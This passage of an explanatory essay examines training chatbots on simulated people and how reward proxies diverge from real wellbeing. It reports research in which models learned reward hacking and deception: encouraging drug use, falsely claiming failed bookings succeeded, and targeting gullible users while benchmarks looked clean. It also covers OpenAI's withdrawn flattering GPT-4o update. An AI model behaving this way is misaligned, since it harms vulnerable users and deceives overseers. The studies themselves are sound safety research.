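| Proxy, comparing actions (KL) | −73.4 | −12.20 |
| Proxy, best result from comparing occupancy | −47.6 | −10.24 |
| True reward, for comparison | −43.4 | −2.65 |

Without regularisation, the simulated patients fared about eight times worse than under the base policy. Regularising by comparing actions prevented this harm but brought no real improvement. Regularising by comparing occupancy achieved about 86% of the possible improvement in the diabetes simulation, even though the proxy gave the cost of insulin more weight than the patient's health. In the pandemic simulation it achieved only about 21%. One likely reason is that the governments' strategies were far from the best available, and a method that keeps the AI close to those strategies can't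 improve on them much.

These results are for the best regularisation strength, which Laidlaw and colleagues identified by looking at the true reward. A developer in the field could not do that. In the diabetes simulation, the method that did best overall beat the base policy at three neighbouring strengths but did worse than the base policy at strengths on either side. So regularisation works, but the developer has to know roughly how much to apply.

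The theory suggests that chatbots will increasingly have the insulin problem. For single replies, comparing actions is equivalent to comparing occupancy. In a long conversation, however, a chatbot could be slightly more flattering in each message than the original model and, after twenty messages, bring the conversation to a state the original would almost never have reached.

### Simulated users who reward bad advice

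Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, ran an experiment much closer to *RLVER*. They trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model from Meta that had already had safety training, on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. A language model played the users, and the training repeated a simple cycle of holding conversations, collecting ratings and adjusting the model towards the conversations with good ratings. There were four kinds of conversation:

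- In therapy talk, a user describes a temptation, such as going back to drugs, and gives a better rating if the chatbot supports it.
- In booking help, the chatbot tries to book a ticket and the booking tool returns an error that the user cannot see. Users rate the chatbot badly if it admits the failure.
- In advice about actions, a user wonders whether to try something harmful, such as smoking. Users who go ahead have a good experience at first and rate the rest of the conversation more highly.
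- In political questions, users like a chatbot that agrees with them.

Before training, the model behaved well nearly everywhere except in some conversations about actions. Within a few training cycles, it learned to encourage drug use, claim that failed bookings had succeeded, leave out the drawbacks of harmful choices and agree with extreme opinions. Larger models from Google's Gemma 2 family, with up to 27 billion parameters, also behaved much worse after training.

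This part of the result is unsurprising, because Williams and colleagues designed the simulated users to reward bad behaviour. They also call one of their set-ups unrealistic. The more informative finding is that the model learned this behaviour at all, since it could find such replies only by random sampling and its safety training discouraged them.

They then made the therapy users more realistic. Most now gave sensible ratings, but a minority still rewarded harmful encouragement. The background notes for this minority implied that they were gullible or over-dependent on the chatbot. Even when they made up only 2% of users, the model learned to recognise them and gave them harmful encouragement, while giving everyone else appropriate advice. This happened even when the notes left out their gullibility, as long as something else in the notes distinguished the two groups.

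Reinforcement learning produces this pattern because encouragement raises the reward with 2% of users and lowers it with the other 98%, so a model gets the most reward by encouraging only the 2%. Averages would barely show the harm. Suppose that in a group of 100 users, two score 20 points higher after the training while their wellbeing falls by 30, and nothing changes for the rest. The average score rises by 0.4 and average wellbeing falls by 0.6, and either change would be easy to mistake for noise.

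Standard tests did not reveal the problem either. The models' scores on public benchmarks for sycophancy (telling people what they want to hear) and toxicity often barely changed, and they did not change for the model trained with 2% vulnerable users. The benchmarks do not contain the cues that set off the behaviour.

Williams and colleagues tried two remedies. Mixing ordinary safety data into the training did little to reduce harm in therapy conversations, even when it made up 75% of the data, but it did improve benchmark results, so the model looked safer than it was. They also used GPT-4o-mini to filter out harmful conversations before the model trained on them, which often reduced the harm. In booking help, however, the model stopped lying about bookings and instead learned to talk users out of them, which is harder for a judge to flag as harmful. For example, it asked users whether they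 were sure about New York in this weather.

When the researchers let a model trained on therapy conversations reason privately before answering, it nearly always justified its harmful replies by appealing to the user's wellbeing. Such reasoning may not reflect how a model reaches its answer, so it is weak evidence about the model's motives. But the result means developers can't rely on a model's stated concern for users as a sign that training has gone well.

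No real person took part, so we cannot tell from the experiment what share of people would reward a chatbot for encouraging them to do something harmful. Williams and colleagues argue that the exact share hardly matters if 2% is enough to produce the harmful behaviour, and that seems right for ratings that people give in the moment. *RLVER*'s simulator is a milder case because it does not instruct its characters to reward harm. But each character's profile specifies which kinds of reply will please them, and a character pleased by the wrong kinds would be equivalent to a vulnerable user. *RLVER* reports no check for such characters.

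### The withdrawn update to GPT-4o

Millions of people later encountered a milder version of the problem that Williams and colleagues found. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, and began withdrawing it three days later. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model tried to please users by flattering them, validating their doubts, fuelling their anger, urging them towards impulsive actions and reinforcing negative emotions. OpenAI acknowledged that this could raise concerns about mental health and emotional over-reliance.

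OpenAI had published a shorter explanation first. In a passage that the programmer Simon Willison quotes, the company admits that it "focused too much on short-term feedback" and did not fully consider how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. The resulting replies were "overly supportive but disingenuous". ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The company promised to change its training techniques and instructions to steer the model away from sycophancy.

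This is the best-documented case of the problem in a product that people used, and the explanation comes from OpenAI, the company with the most reason to play it down. The cause is harder to isolate than in an experiment, because an update changes many things at once. OpenAI was also optimising for approval, and a wellbeing score is supposed to be a better target, though how much better depends on the score. A score taken at the end of a conversation, like *RLVER*'s, is also short-term feedback, and a man whose anger the chatbot has just endorsed may well finish the conversation in a good mood. Finding out whether he was worse off would take a trial that followed users for weeks.

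### When a proxy stays useful

Four of Pan and colleagues' nine proxies did no damage as the networks grew. In one version of the video game, a proxy that rewarded a plane for surviving while shooting as little as possible also raised the true reward, the game score, because planes that survived longer passed more checkpoints. On Gao and colleagues' curve, optimisation at first brings a real improvement. A score and wellbeing therefore often diverge, but this is not inevitable, and the theory gives some idea of what prevents it.

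Laidlaw and colleagues offer the most explicit guarantee. Let $r$ be the correlation between the proxy and the true reward under the base policy. Let $\Delta_{\text{proxy}}$ and $\Delta_{\text{true}}$ be the gains over the base policy, each in units of that reward's standard deviation. Then

$$\Delta_{\text{true}} \ \ge\ \frac{1}{r}\left(\Delta_{\text{proxy}} - \sqrt{(1-r^2)\,\chi^2}\right)$$

where $\chi^2$ measures how much the trained policy's occupancy differs from the base policy's. It is zero if the two are the same and grows quickly if the trained policy often reaches states that used to be rare. Suppose the correlation is 0.8, the proxy has risen by 0.9 and $\chi^2$ is 1. The true reward must then have risen by at least $(0.9 - 0.6)/0.8$, or about 0.38. If the AI had to move further to get the same rise, so that $\chi^2$ was 4, the bracket would be negative and the guarantee would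 disappear. It would also disappear if the correlation were 0.3.

A developer needs three numbers to use this result, and two of them come from the simulator. The third, the correlation, requires measuring real wellbeing, but only under ordinary care, where it is safest to measure. The guarantee also requires that the trained policy only do things the base policy sometimes does. If every carer in the data had split her time evenly, nobody would have seen the effect of nine hours of soothing, and the guarantee could not protect the stroke patient.

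The score's omissions matter too. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that an incomplete goal is safe if the robot holds everything else constant, though they admit this is hard to arrange when nobody can list everything else. Their other solution is to reward whatever currently matters most and to change the goal as things improve. In the stroke example, with the hours split evenly, an extra hour of restoring ability does three times as much good as an extra hour of soothing. A score that counted only ability would move the carer towards nine hours of restoring and one of soothing, and the man's wellbeing would rise from 8.94 to 10. If the score then stayed the same, she would spend the last hour of soothing on restoring too, and his wellbeing would fall to 9.49. He would still be much better off than under the original questionnaire, which covered both activities but gave them the wrong weights.

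This approach relies on the AI not wrecking something that the score omits in return for a negligible gain. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that if it might do so, the only way to guarantee no loss is to switch it off at once. The AI must also act slowly enough for people to measure how the subject is really doing and change the score before the AI does too much harm. The training in *RLVER* includes no measurements of real people, so nobody can tell when the score needs changing.

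## Whether training on simulated people carries over to real ones

An AI trained only on simulated people will help real people to the extent that they respond as the simulated ones did. No simulator reproduces real responses exactly, so a developer needs to know how much error is tolerable. The theory is discouraging, but the experimental results are more mixed, and the best come from medicine.

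### How small errors add up

Suppose a reply calms a real person 70% of the time and a simulated person 70.5% of the time, and otherwise leaves them upset. The probabilities of calm and upset are each off by 0.005, so the total error is 0.01. That would be very accurate for a simulator of human beings.

A standard result in the theory of reinforcement learning, the simulation lemma, limits how far such errors can distort the total reward. Suppose the AI earns between 0 and 1 at every step, and a reward $t$ steps away counts for $\gamma^t$ of an immediate one. Let $\epsilon$ be the largest total error of this kind in any situation. If the same policy earns $V_{\text{sim}}$ on average in the simulator and $V_{\text{real}}$ with real people, then

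$$\left|V_{\text{sim}} - V_{\text{real}}\right| \le \frac{\gamma\,\epsilon}{2(1-\gamma)^2}$$

With $\gamma = 0.99$, the highest possible total is 100. With $\epsilon = 0.01$, the bound is

$$\frac{0.99 \times 0.01}{2 \times 0.01^2} = 49.5$$

So if a policy scores 90 in this excellent simulator, the lemma guarantees only that it is worth at least 40.5 in reality.

The number is so large because a mistake about how a person reacts affects every later step. At each step there is a 0.5% chance that the simulated person ends up in a state that the real person would not have been in. At worst, that eliminates all the reward still to come, up to 100. The discounted number of steps at which it can happen is 99, and $0.005 \times 100 \times 99 = 49.5$. If the person's reactions were simulated perfectly but each step's score were off by 0.01, the total could shift by only 1 point.

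The bound also grows with the square of the horizon. If $\gamma$ is 0.995, so that the AI looks about twice as far ahead, the highest possible total doubles to 200 but the bound quadruples to 199, so the lemma guarantees practically nothing.

This worst case is rather extreme. It assumes that the simulator is wrong in the same direction in every situation the policy meets, and that no conversation can recover from a wrong turn. A real person who takes a remark slightly worse than expected is often back to the same mood two sentences later. The bound is also loose, because the calculation above lets a conversation go permanently wrong repeatedly, when this can happen only once. Correcting for this lowers the 49.5 to about 33.

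Short conversations also give the simulator fewer chances to make a mistake. *RLVER*'s conversations last about eight exchanges, and the simulator's final score is the only reward. If the simulator had a 0.5% chance of making a mistake in each exchange, at most 4% of conversations would contain one, which could move the average final score by no more than 4 points out of 100. But 0.5% is very optimistic for a language model playing a human being. At 10% per exchange, up to 57% of conversations would contain a mistake.

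### Why training finds the errors

The lemma applies to one fixed policy, but training makes the problem worse by choosing among policies based on how well they do in the simulator.

A hypothetical simulator is perfect except in one respect. If the AI tells a joke when a simulated person is at their angriest, the person always laughs, and the conversation ends with a score of 95. A real person would walk out, and the true score would be 20. Every other conversation scores 70 in both the simulator and reality. Human carers tell such a joke in about one in a thousand conversations, so a researcher who compared the simulator with the carers' records would find an average error of 0.075 points and reasonably conclude that the simulator was accurate.

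The AI then trains on the simulator's scores. It eventually tries the joke, which the simulator scores at 95, so the algorithm makes the joke more likely. By the end of training, the AI tells it every time. The simulated score has risen from 70 to 95, while the true score has fallen from 70 to 20. The simulator's average error has grown a thousandfold, even though the simulator hasn't changed.

As with any noisy score, selecting the AI behaviour that scores highest also selects for errors in the AI's favour. Errors in the other direction don't cancel these out. If the simulator wrongly had people storm out whenever the AI asked about their family, the AI would stop asking, and the developer would never see how inaccurate the simulated reactions were.

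### How simulated users differ from people

Language models that play people make fairly consistent errors. Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, measured these errors using τ-bench, a test in which a language model plays an airline or shop customer and an AI agent tries to help. They recruited 451 people to play the customer instead, with the same agent and the same 165 tasks, and compared 31 language models with these people.

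The comparison covers four kinds of behaviour: style of communication, how customers give information, how they ask for clarification and how they react to the agent's mistakes. It also covers how often the agent succeeded and how the customers rated it afterwards. For each behaviour, if people show it at a rate $H$ and the simulator at a rate $M$, the similarity is

$$\frac{2\min(M, H)}{M + H} \times 100$$

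For instance, if people expressed annoyance in 20% of their messages and a simulator did so in 5%, the similarity would be 40. The overall index is the average of the six parts. Zhou and colleagues gathered three separate groups of people, so they could also measure how similar the groups were to each other, which is the highest similarity one could expect from a simulator.

| | People | DeepSeek-V3.1 | UserLM-8B |
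|---|---|---|---|
| Style of communication | 87.4 | 45.1 | 30.8 |
| Giving information | 97.9 | 86.6 | 50.8 |
| Asking for clarification | 88.0 | 74.5 | 56.8 |
| Reacting to mistakes | 93.5 | 87.6 | 80.0 |
| Agent's success rate | 91.9 | 88.1 | 86.0 |
| Rating the agent | 97.4 | 74.3 | 67.4 |
| Overall | 92.7 | 76.0 | 62.0 |

DeepSeek-V3.1 did best of the 31 models. This is mildly reassuring because *RLVER* uses an earlier version of it to play the upset people. UserLM-8B, a small model trained specifically to write like a user, did much worse.

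The simulated customers were too cooperative. They tended to give all their details at the start, seldom seemed unsure what they wanted, and quietly tried something else when the agent made a mistake, instead of complaining as people would. This made the agent's job easier, and its success rate was higher with simulated customers than with people. The simulated customers also rated the agent too highly afterwards, with GPT-5.1's overall ratings exceeding people's by 18% of the scale.

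Excessive cooperation is probably a bigger problem for training than generous ratings, because a simulated person who volunteers everything gives the AI no practice in drawing out somebody who doesn't. If a simulator added the same 18% to every rating, an algorithm that compares several conversations about the same situation would be unaffected, because the extra points cancel out. Generous ratings harm training when the generosity depends on what the AI did, for example if simulated people forgive a careless reply that real people would resent.

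People who want to change a flight differ from people in distress, and the humans in this study were also acting, since they followed written instructions for pay. A little evidence suggests that simulated patients have the same fault. *Toward Accessible Psychotherapy Training Using AI-Driven Interactive Patient Avatars* (Riachi, Kamber and colleagues, 2026) describes a virtual patient for human therapists to practise on, with profiles based on transcripts of real therapy. Two psychologists, a very small sample, tried it and found it realistic but sometimes too cooperative and too familiar with the therapy.

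### When only the simulator changes

An unrealistic simulator might still be good enough to learn from. Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* by training several copies of one small assistant, changing only the simulated user.

One kind of simulator was a language model instructed to play a human user who wants a particular thing, such as a more concise version of a text. For the other kind, Suh and colleagues trained the same language model to predict what real users had typed in WildChat, a large collection of conversations between people and chatbots. The simulated conversations lasted up to five exchanges. Two other language models were then given the whole conversation and the user's goal, and graded the assistant's replies from 0 to 10.

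Then 283 people talked to the trained assistants and said which they preferred. The assistant trained with the role-playing model won 50.6% of comparisons with its own untrained version (with a margin of error of 4.2 points), so people showed no clear preference between the two, even though the assistant's rewards had risen during training. The assistant trained with the simulator fitted to real messages won 58.1% of comparisons with the untrained version and 57.3% with the assistant trained with the role-playing model, each with a margin of error of 3.8 points.

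This is the cleanest evidence on the question, because the graders and the algorithm were the same throughout. It shows that a simulator's behaviour alone can determine whether training benefits real users. It doesn't show that the fitted simulator is good in absolute terms, because an assistant that wins 58% of the time is a modest improvement. The study also measured preferences about everyday tasks rather than wellbeing.

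Suh and colleagues also tried to make role-play work by starting conversations with a real user's first message, adding personalities (an impatient user, for example) and using larger models. They tested the results on WildBench, a set of difficult requests from real users, and had language models check each reply against a list of requirements.

| Simulated user during training | Wins against the untrained assistant |
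|---|---|
| Role-play, 14 billion parameters | 55.4% |
| The same, with real first messages | 59.9% |
| Role-play with personalities, 14 billion | 61.3% |
| Role-play with personalities, newer model, 32 billion | 63.3% |
| Fitted to real messages, 7 billion | 67.9% |
| Fitted to real messages, 14 billion | 68.4% |
| Fitted to real messages, 32 billion | 75.0% |

Giving the role-players personalities helped, but making them larger helped little, if at all. In a direct comparison, the assistant trained with the 32-billion-parameter role-player beat the one trained with the 14-billion-parameter role-player 52.3% of the time, which is within the margin of error. Training with the smallest fitted simulator produced a better assistant than training with the largest role-player.

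The likely reason is that a role-playing model has too little information about how real people ramble, lose patience or leave out the important part, and making the model larger doesn't add any. Its developers trained it to be a clear and helpful assistant, so when asked to play a user, it plays a clear and helpful one, and a larger model follows the same instruction more skilfully. Suh and colleagues describe role-players as nearly deterministic, so an assistant trained with them encounters only a narrow range of the conversations it will later have. A model fitted to real messages has the missing information in its training data, and a larger one can learn more of it.

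Mehri, Laban and colleagues (2026) found something similar with a different method in *Measuring and Mitigating the Distributional Gap Between Real and Simulated User Behaviors*. They sorted real and simulated conversations into 500 groups by user behavior, then measured how differently real and simulated users were spread across the groups. For coding conversations, two sets of real users differed by 0.028, while the closest of 24 simulators differed from real users by 0.246. Larger models were closer to real users in only some model families. In a preliminary test on writing tasks, one small model was closer to real users before its developers trained it as an assistant than afterwards, which fits the explanation above.

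Fitting a simulator to real messages only partly solves the problem, though. UserLM-8B came closest of the 24 simulators to real users on writing tasks, but Mehri and colleagues warn that its training data overlapped with their test data, and it scored only 62.0 with airline and shop customers. A simulator can apparently learn one population well and still be poor at another. Fitting one to lonely eighty-year-olds would require many records of their real conversations, which simulation was supposed to make unnecessary.

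*RLVER* simulates upset people with models that role-play from detailed profiles, so these simulations probably belong with the personality versions in the table. That would suggest the training has some benefit for real people, but much less than *RLVER*'s test scores imply.

### Psychiatrists in the patient's chair

The strongest evidence that training on simulated people can carry over to real ones comes from Google. In *Training language models in simulation for psychiatric intake*, Schmidgall, Strother and colleagues (2026) trained a small model, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, to conduct the first interview with a psychiatric patient. It must take a history, propose diagnoses, judge urgency and suggest a plan.

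A second language model played the patients, using 48,243 invented cases. Like *RLVER*'s simulator, it updated the patient's state before writing each line. That state included a mood, such as anxious or frustrated, and a level of reliability, such as truthful, forgetful or inclined to play things down. Patients withheld important facts until the interviewer had earned some trust or asked the right question, so they were deliberately less cooperative than τ-bench's customers.

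The reward comes from a third language model, which reads the whole interview and the paperwork. In simplified form it is

$$R = 3\,R_{\text{clinical}} - F_{\text{critical}} - F_{\text{safety}} - E$$

where $R_{\text{clinical}}$ is a grade between 0 and 1 for how well the interviewer did the job, the two $F$ terms are penalties for the worst failure in each of two groups, and $E$ covers technical errors and excessive length. An interview with a grade of 0.8 earns 2.4. If the interviewer also recommends a drug that is dangerous for this patient, it loses 3.0 and ends up at −0.6, lower than a mediocre but harmless interview with a grade of 0.4, which earns 1.2. Diagnosis and management make up about half of the grade, so charm alone will not get the model far.

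To test the result with people, Schmidgall and colleagues had 32 psychiatrists play patients in 60 cases. In each case, the same psychiatrist texted with both the trained and untrained models, at least two days apart and in random order, without knowing which was which. Another 15 psychiatrists scored the transcripts, also blind. The two models had identical instructions and tools.

The trained model got the higher score in 46 of the 60 pairs (76.7%). Psychiatrists considered its list of possible diagnoses appropriate in 68.3% of interviews, compared with 33.3% for the untrained model. On an 18-item rubric from a British medical examination, where 3 out of 5 means satisfactory, the trained model averaged 3.04 and the untrained model 2.32.

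The largest gains were in history-taking, such as asking about past illnesses and other symptoms. The psychiatrists who played the patients also rated the trained model as more empathic (3.39 against 2.89) and better at building rapport. However, the independent scorers' ratings of how well the two models fostered a relationship did not differ significantly, and scores on a general patient questionnaire rose only from 2.79 to 3.01, which could be chance.

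The trained model was still far from safe to use alone. In the interviews with psychiatrists, it recommended comprehensive and appropriate treatment only 46.7% of the time, and something inappropriate 11.7% of the time. In a separate set of simulated interviews, it missed at least one critical question 60.6% of the time. This is a strict test, and the untrained model failed it 96.9% of the time.

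The most serious failures appeared in 256 simulated cases that Schmidgall and colleagues designed to provoke mistakes. In 12.9% of these, the trained model failed to refer a patient urgently enough, down from 30.5% before training. Typically the patient had hidden a crisis behind an ordinary physical complaint. A filter that checks the model's output for dangerous advice can't catch this, because the model's mistake is failing to ask a question.

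### Sixty turns against eight

With psychiatrists as patients, the trained model took a median of 60 turns per interview, compared with 8 for the untrained model. The longest interview took 165 turns.

The scorers may have been rewarding length, since a model that asks seven times as many questions will collect more history whatever its skill. Schmidgall and colleagues found that the pairs with the biggest differences in length did not have significantly bigger differences in score (a correlation of 0.18). But nearly all the trained model's interviews were long, so the effect of length is hard to isolate. A psychiatrist taking part in a study will also tolerate sixty questions better than someone who hasn't slept for three days.

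I would worry more about a different comparison.

The study measured several differences between interviews with simulated patients and interviews with psychiatrists playing patients, using the same language model to score both from 0 to 1. The untrained model took 8 turns with either kind of patient, while the trained model took 16 with simulated patients and 60 with psychiatrists.

| | Untrained model | Trained model |
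|---|---|---|
| Median turns, simulated patient | 8 | 16 |
| Median turns, psychiatrist as patient | 8 | 60 |
| Extra score when the patient is simulated | 0.10 | 0.23 |
| Correlation between scores with simulated patients and with psychiatrists | 0.68 | 0.43 |

In every row, the simulator was a better guide to the untrained model than to the trained one. A developer who checked the simulator on the untrained model before training would have found that interviews were the right length and that scores matched fairly well. Training would produce this pattern if it moved the model towards situations that the simulator gets wrong. The correlations have wide margins of error, and the psychiatrists used a different chat program from the simulation's, which could account for some of the gap. But the difference in extra score is well outside its margin of error.

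Training had also penalised interviews of 30 turns or more, with the full penalty beyond 40. The model learned to be thorough with simulated patients, who let it finish in 16 turns. It was also thorough with psychiatrists, but it did not learn to stop in time with real people, and the typical interview ran far past 40 turns.

### Where simulated and human tests disagreed

Simulated tests exaggerated the improvement. The table gives the average gain divided by how much the gain varied from case to case.

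| Who played the patient | Who scored the interview | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| Psychiatrist | Psychiatrist | 0.71 |
| Psychiatrist | Language model | 1.48 |
| Simulator | Language model | 2.11 |

The first step, from 0.71 to 1.48, uses the same transcripts, so the whole difference comes from the scorer. The language model preferred the trained interviewer in 55 of the 60 pairs, including all 14 in which psychiatrists did not. It therefore did not help identify the cases where training had failed to improve the interview. This may be partly because the scorer is from the same model family as the one that supplied the training reward. With a scorer from OpenAI, the measured improvement in simulated interviews was smaller (0.165 against 0.270).

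The simulated patients also exaggerated the gain from training. When the language model did all the scoring, the gain was more than a third lower with psychiatrists playing the patients (0.21) than with simulated patients (0.34). The simulation was also nearly useless for predicting which cases would improve most, since the correlation between the gain in simulation and the gain according to psychiatrists was 0.09.

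Schmidgall and colleagues conclude that simulated tests can rank models but can't measure how far apart they are. That seems right for these two models, which differ a lot, but relying on the ranking would be riskier when the difference is small. The 12.9% failure rate also comes from simulated patients and a language model's scoring. If both make the trained model look better than it is, as they did elsewhere, it would miss more emergencies among real patients.

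### Two more systems trained on simulated patients

The psychiatric study builds on earlier work by an overlapping team. In *ResidencyRL*, Liévin, Schmidgall and colleagues (2026) trained a larger Google model on about 57,000 simulated medical consultations. One simulated patient, Wendi, is a 33-year-old with swollen lips. She says she takes "a blood pressure pill" and names it only if the doctor asks. The pill is lisinopril, which she started two weeks ago. It is causing the swelling, so a model that doesn't ask for the pill's name misses the cause.

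Clinicians compared 97 pairs of consultations and preferred the trained model's in 87.6% of them. This is higher than the psychiatric study's 76.7%, but the evidence is weaker because the clinicians were reading conversations with simulated patients. The clinicians mostly rewarded thoroughness. The trained model won 90.7% of comparisons on completeness of information. On empathy and tone, it won 29.9%, lost 8.2% and tied in the rest.

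Tests with other simulators gave smaller improvements. Correct diagnoses rose from 81.4% to 85.6% on one set of cases from outside the project, and from 53.5% to 60.0% on another. Each increase could be due to chance. On a test of care over three visits, management and communication clearly improved, but diagnosis did not. Liévin and colleagues also mention that without a penalty for length, the model resorted to going through every possible symptom, which may partly explain what happened in the sixty-turn interviews.

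Huang, Chbeir and colleagues (2026), in *TherapyGym*, did the same for cognitive behavioural therapy, in which a therapist helps a patient examine and change unhelpful thoughts and habits. Supervisors of human therapists use a standard scale to rate 11 skills, such as setting an agenda and giving homework, from 0 to 6. Huang and colleagues dropped two skills on which their experts did not agree well enough and had a language model rate the other nine. The reward for a conversation is

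$$R = \sum_{i=1}^{9} \frac{\text{skill}_i}{6} - 0.1 \times (\text{number of safety failures})$$

One of the four possible safety failures is not dealing with a crisis. By this formula, ignoring a suicidal patient lowers the score by 0.1, the same as scoring 0.6 of a point lower on setting an agenda. That penalty looks far too small. Safety failures did become much more common when the researchers removed it, but a system that could gain a point of skill by ignoring a crisis would still get a higher score overall.

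The training improved the chatbot's performance, though it was tested only on simulated patients. Two experts rated 20 conversations from each version without knowing which version they were reading. The average skill score rose from 0.15 to 0.57, where 0.5 is satisfactory, and the share of conversations in which the chatbot failed to deal with a crisis fell from 50% to 20%. The gains also held with two patient simulators that the chatbot had not trained with.

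Huang and colleagues also applied their automatic scorer to 133 real counselling sessions led by clinicians, and the results suggest caution about the scale. The scorer correctly rated the good sessions above the poor ones, with averages of 0.41 and 0.13, but it had given the trained chatbot, a model small enough to run on a laptop, 0.59. The chatbot more likely scored higher because it had been trained to display the skills on the list than because it was a better therapist. The clinicians were probably focusing on their clients and may not have been using this kind of therapy at all.

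### Rewarding conduct or rewarding outcomes

*RLVER* rewards the AI for how the simulated person feels at the end, whereas all three clinical systems reward the AI's conduct. A judge compares what the AI did with a list of things that a good doctor or therapist does. The psychiatric simulator does track the patient's mood, and a patient in a better mood may reveal more, but the mood itself is not part of the reward.

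| | Reward | Who played the patient or user in the main test | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| *RLVER* | Simulated person's final emotion score | Language model | 13.3 to 79.2 on the emotion score |
| Suh and colleagues, role-play | Grade for the assistant's replies | 283 people | Won 50.6% |
| Suh and colleagues, fitted simulator | Grade for the assistant's replies | 283 people | Won 58.1% |
| Schmidgall and colleagues | Clinical rubric and safety penalties | 32 psychiatrists | Won 76.7% |
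| Liévin and colleagues | Clinical rubric and safety penalties | Language model | Won 87.6% |
| Huang and colleagues | Therapy skills and safety penalties | Language model | 0.15 to 0.57 on skills |

Training that rewards conduct should carry over to real people better than training that rewards outcomes. Asking Wendi for the name of her pill is the right thing to do whether or not the simulator is accurate about how she would feel about the question. Errors in the simulator still affect which situations the AI practises in, but not what counts as doing well in them. With an outcome reward, the same errors affect both. If the simulated office worker is too easily pleased by compliments, the conversation goes the wrong way and the AI is also rewarded for it.

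However, rewarding conduct was not enough by itself. The assistants that Suh and colleagues trained also received grades for their replies, yet the one trained with a plain role-player did not improve with real users. The psychiatric model was also trained with role-players, but they were far more elaborate, and its test was easier. In that test, the psychiatrists played patients using role sheets that specified what to hold back and when to reveal it, much as the simulator's instructions did. Other psychiatrists then scored the interviews on skills similar to those in the training rubric. Schmidgall and colleagues acknowledge that psychiatrists may present symptoms in a textbook way. Real patients have no role sheet, and many don't know which facts are important.

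No one has yet trained the same model in the same simulator with each kind of reward and tested both versions on people, so the clinical results might be due more to better base models or more demanding patients than to the choice of reward.

Conduct rewards are also limited because somebody has to know what good conduct is. Medicine has examinations and guidelines that people have argued over for decades, but there is no comparable rubric for keeping an old man company, and one that somebody wrote in an afternoon could easily miss what he values. τ-bench scores an agent by a simple rule, whether the database ends up in the right state, and Zhou and colleagues found that this had little to do with how good people thought the service was.

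Even a good rubric measures only conduct, which is a means to the patient's health. The simulator that Liévin and colleagues used does not model what a treatment does to the body, so Wendi's swollen lips never go down. The judge compares the plan with the case notes, on the assumption that a sound plan would have worked. Liévin and colleagues mention DoctorAgent-RL, another system trained by reinforcement learning, whose developers have tested its questioning on real patients. But none of the three clinical studies here treated a real patient or followed one afterwards, so none has shown that anyone's health improved.

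## What happens to people's wellbeing after the conversation

The simulated office worker in *RLVER* gives his final score after about eight exchanges, and the simulation ends there. Whether a conversation helps a real office worker depends on what he does when he goes back to the same boss on Monday and on how he is sleeping a few weeks later. Several research groups have followed chatbot users for that long, and in the two largest trials, how people felt at the end of a conversation was a poor predictor of how they were doing later.

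### Crediting a reply for a result three weeks later

Suppose a developer wanted to reward the AI for lasting benefit, and asked each real person about their wellbeing three weeks after an eight-reply conversation. The answer would be

$$R = c_1 + c_2 + \dots + c_8 + L$$

where $c_1$ is what the AI's first reply contributed, $c_2$ the second, and so on, and $L$ is everything else in the person's life. The developer sees only $R$. If it is high, the fourth reply may have been excellent, or the boss may have gone on holiday. Working out which actions deserve the credit for a later result is called the credit-assignment problem.

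Reinforcement learning usually handles this by averaging. The algorithm credits all eight replies with the result and relies on a large number of conversations to cancel out the luck. How large depends on the size of the effect compared with $L$. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of $d$ standard deviations between two ways of talking, a researcher needs roughly

$$n \approx \frac{15.7}{d^2}$$

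people in each group. If one way of talking improves mood at the end of the conversation by half a standard deviation, 63 people per group will do. If it improves wellbeing three weeks later by 0.05, the number is about 6,300.

Training needs some certainty at each step, though less than that. Wang and colleagues used 32 conversations per update. If 16 people heard the better way of talking and 16 the worse, an effect of 0.05 would give the better group the higher average only about 56% of the time, so nearly half the updates would push the AI in the wrong direction. The feedback is also sparse. Someone who talks to the AI every weekday for a month might receive 160 replies but fill in only one questionnaire, at the end.

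A simulator could estimate in seconds how someone will be doing three weeks after a conversation. But it would have to predict three weeks of that person's life, and a simulator's errors grow quickly with the length of time it covers.

Anderson and colleagues argue that developers fall back on signals they can score immediately, such as engagement, helpfulness or emotional resonance, and that training follows whichever signal is plentiful. They add that tests of single conversations miss harm that builds up through small nudges. In one case reported in the press, a user caught up in an increasingly detached story asked the chatbot for sanity checks and admitted to mounting stress, but the conversation carried on. Rewarding a system for each turn gives it no incentive to end a pleasant conversation.

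Denton, Davani and colleagues (2026), most of them at Google, call this reliance on immediate preferences "alignment myopia" in their paper *Alignment Myopia in Generative AI*. They object to the assumption, behind the usual training methods, that what people prefer in the moment is a reliable guide to what will benefit them. In-the-moment ratings reflect relief and comfort, but not a gradual loss of skill or of patience with other people. They cite a year-long study of cancer specialists in which AI raised productivity at first while the doctors' expertise slowly eroded. They also suggest that someone used to a companion with no needs of its own may find ordinary friends more demanding.

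Denton and colleagues attribute only some of these harms to training, and they also describe some good lasting effects. For instance, rehearsing a difficult conversation with an AI can make a person more confident in the real one. Their paper synthesizes other people's research, and it presents many of the risks as things that "may" happen. They make a good case that immediate ratings can miss lasting harm, but it would take experiments to find out how often that happens.

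Such experiments can measure whether people liked the conversation, whether they felt better when it ended, and whether they were better off weeks later. These outcomes are easy to confuse. A man might enjoy an argument about football that leaves him irritable, or resent a conversation that gets him to see a doctor in time.

### Advice that people followed

Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues (2025), in *People readily follow personal advice from AI*, measured how people felt at the end of a conversation and how they were doing later. In July 2025 they recruited 2,302 adults, broadly representative of the UK. Most spent 20 minutes talking to GPT-4o about a problem with their health, career or relationships. About one in nine, chosen at random, talked to it about a hobby instead. The study used a version of GPT-4o from May 2024, a year older than the flattering update that OpenAI withdrew.

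Participants answered questionnaires before the conversation, right after it, and two to three weeks later. The questions covered depression, anxiety, sleep, physical symptoms, social life and mood, and the researchers combined the answers into one wellbeing score. About 95% of participants completed the last round, which paid £18 an hour. A company that emailed a questionnaire to its users would probably get far fewer replies, and users who were doing badly might be the least likely to respond.

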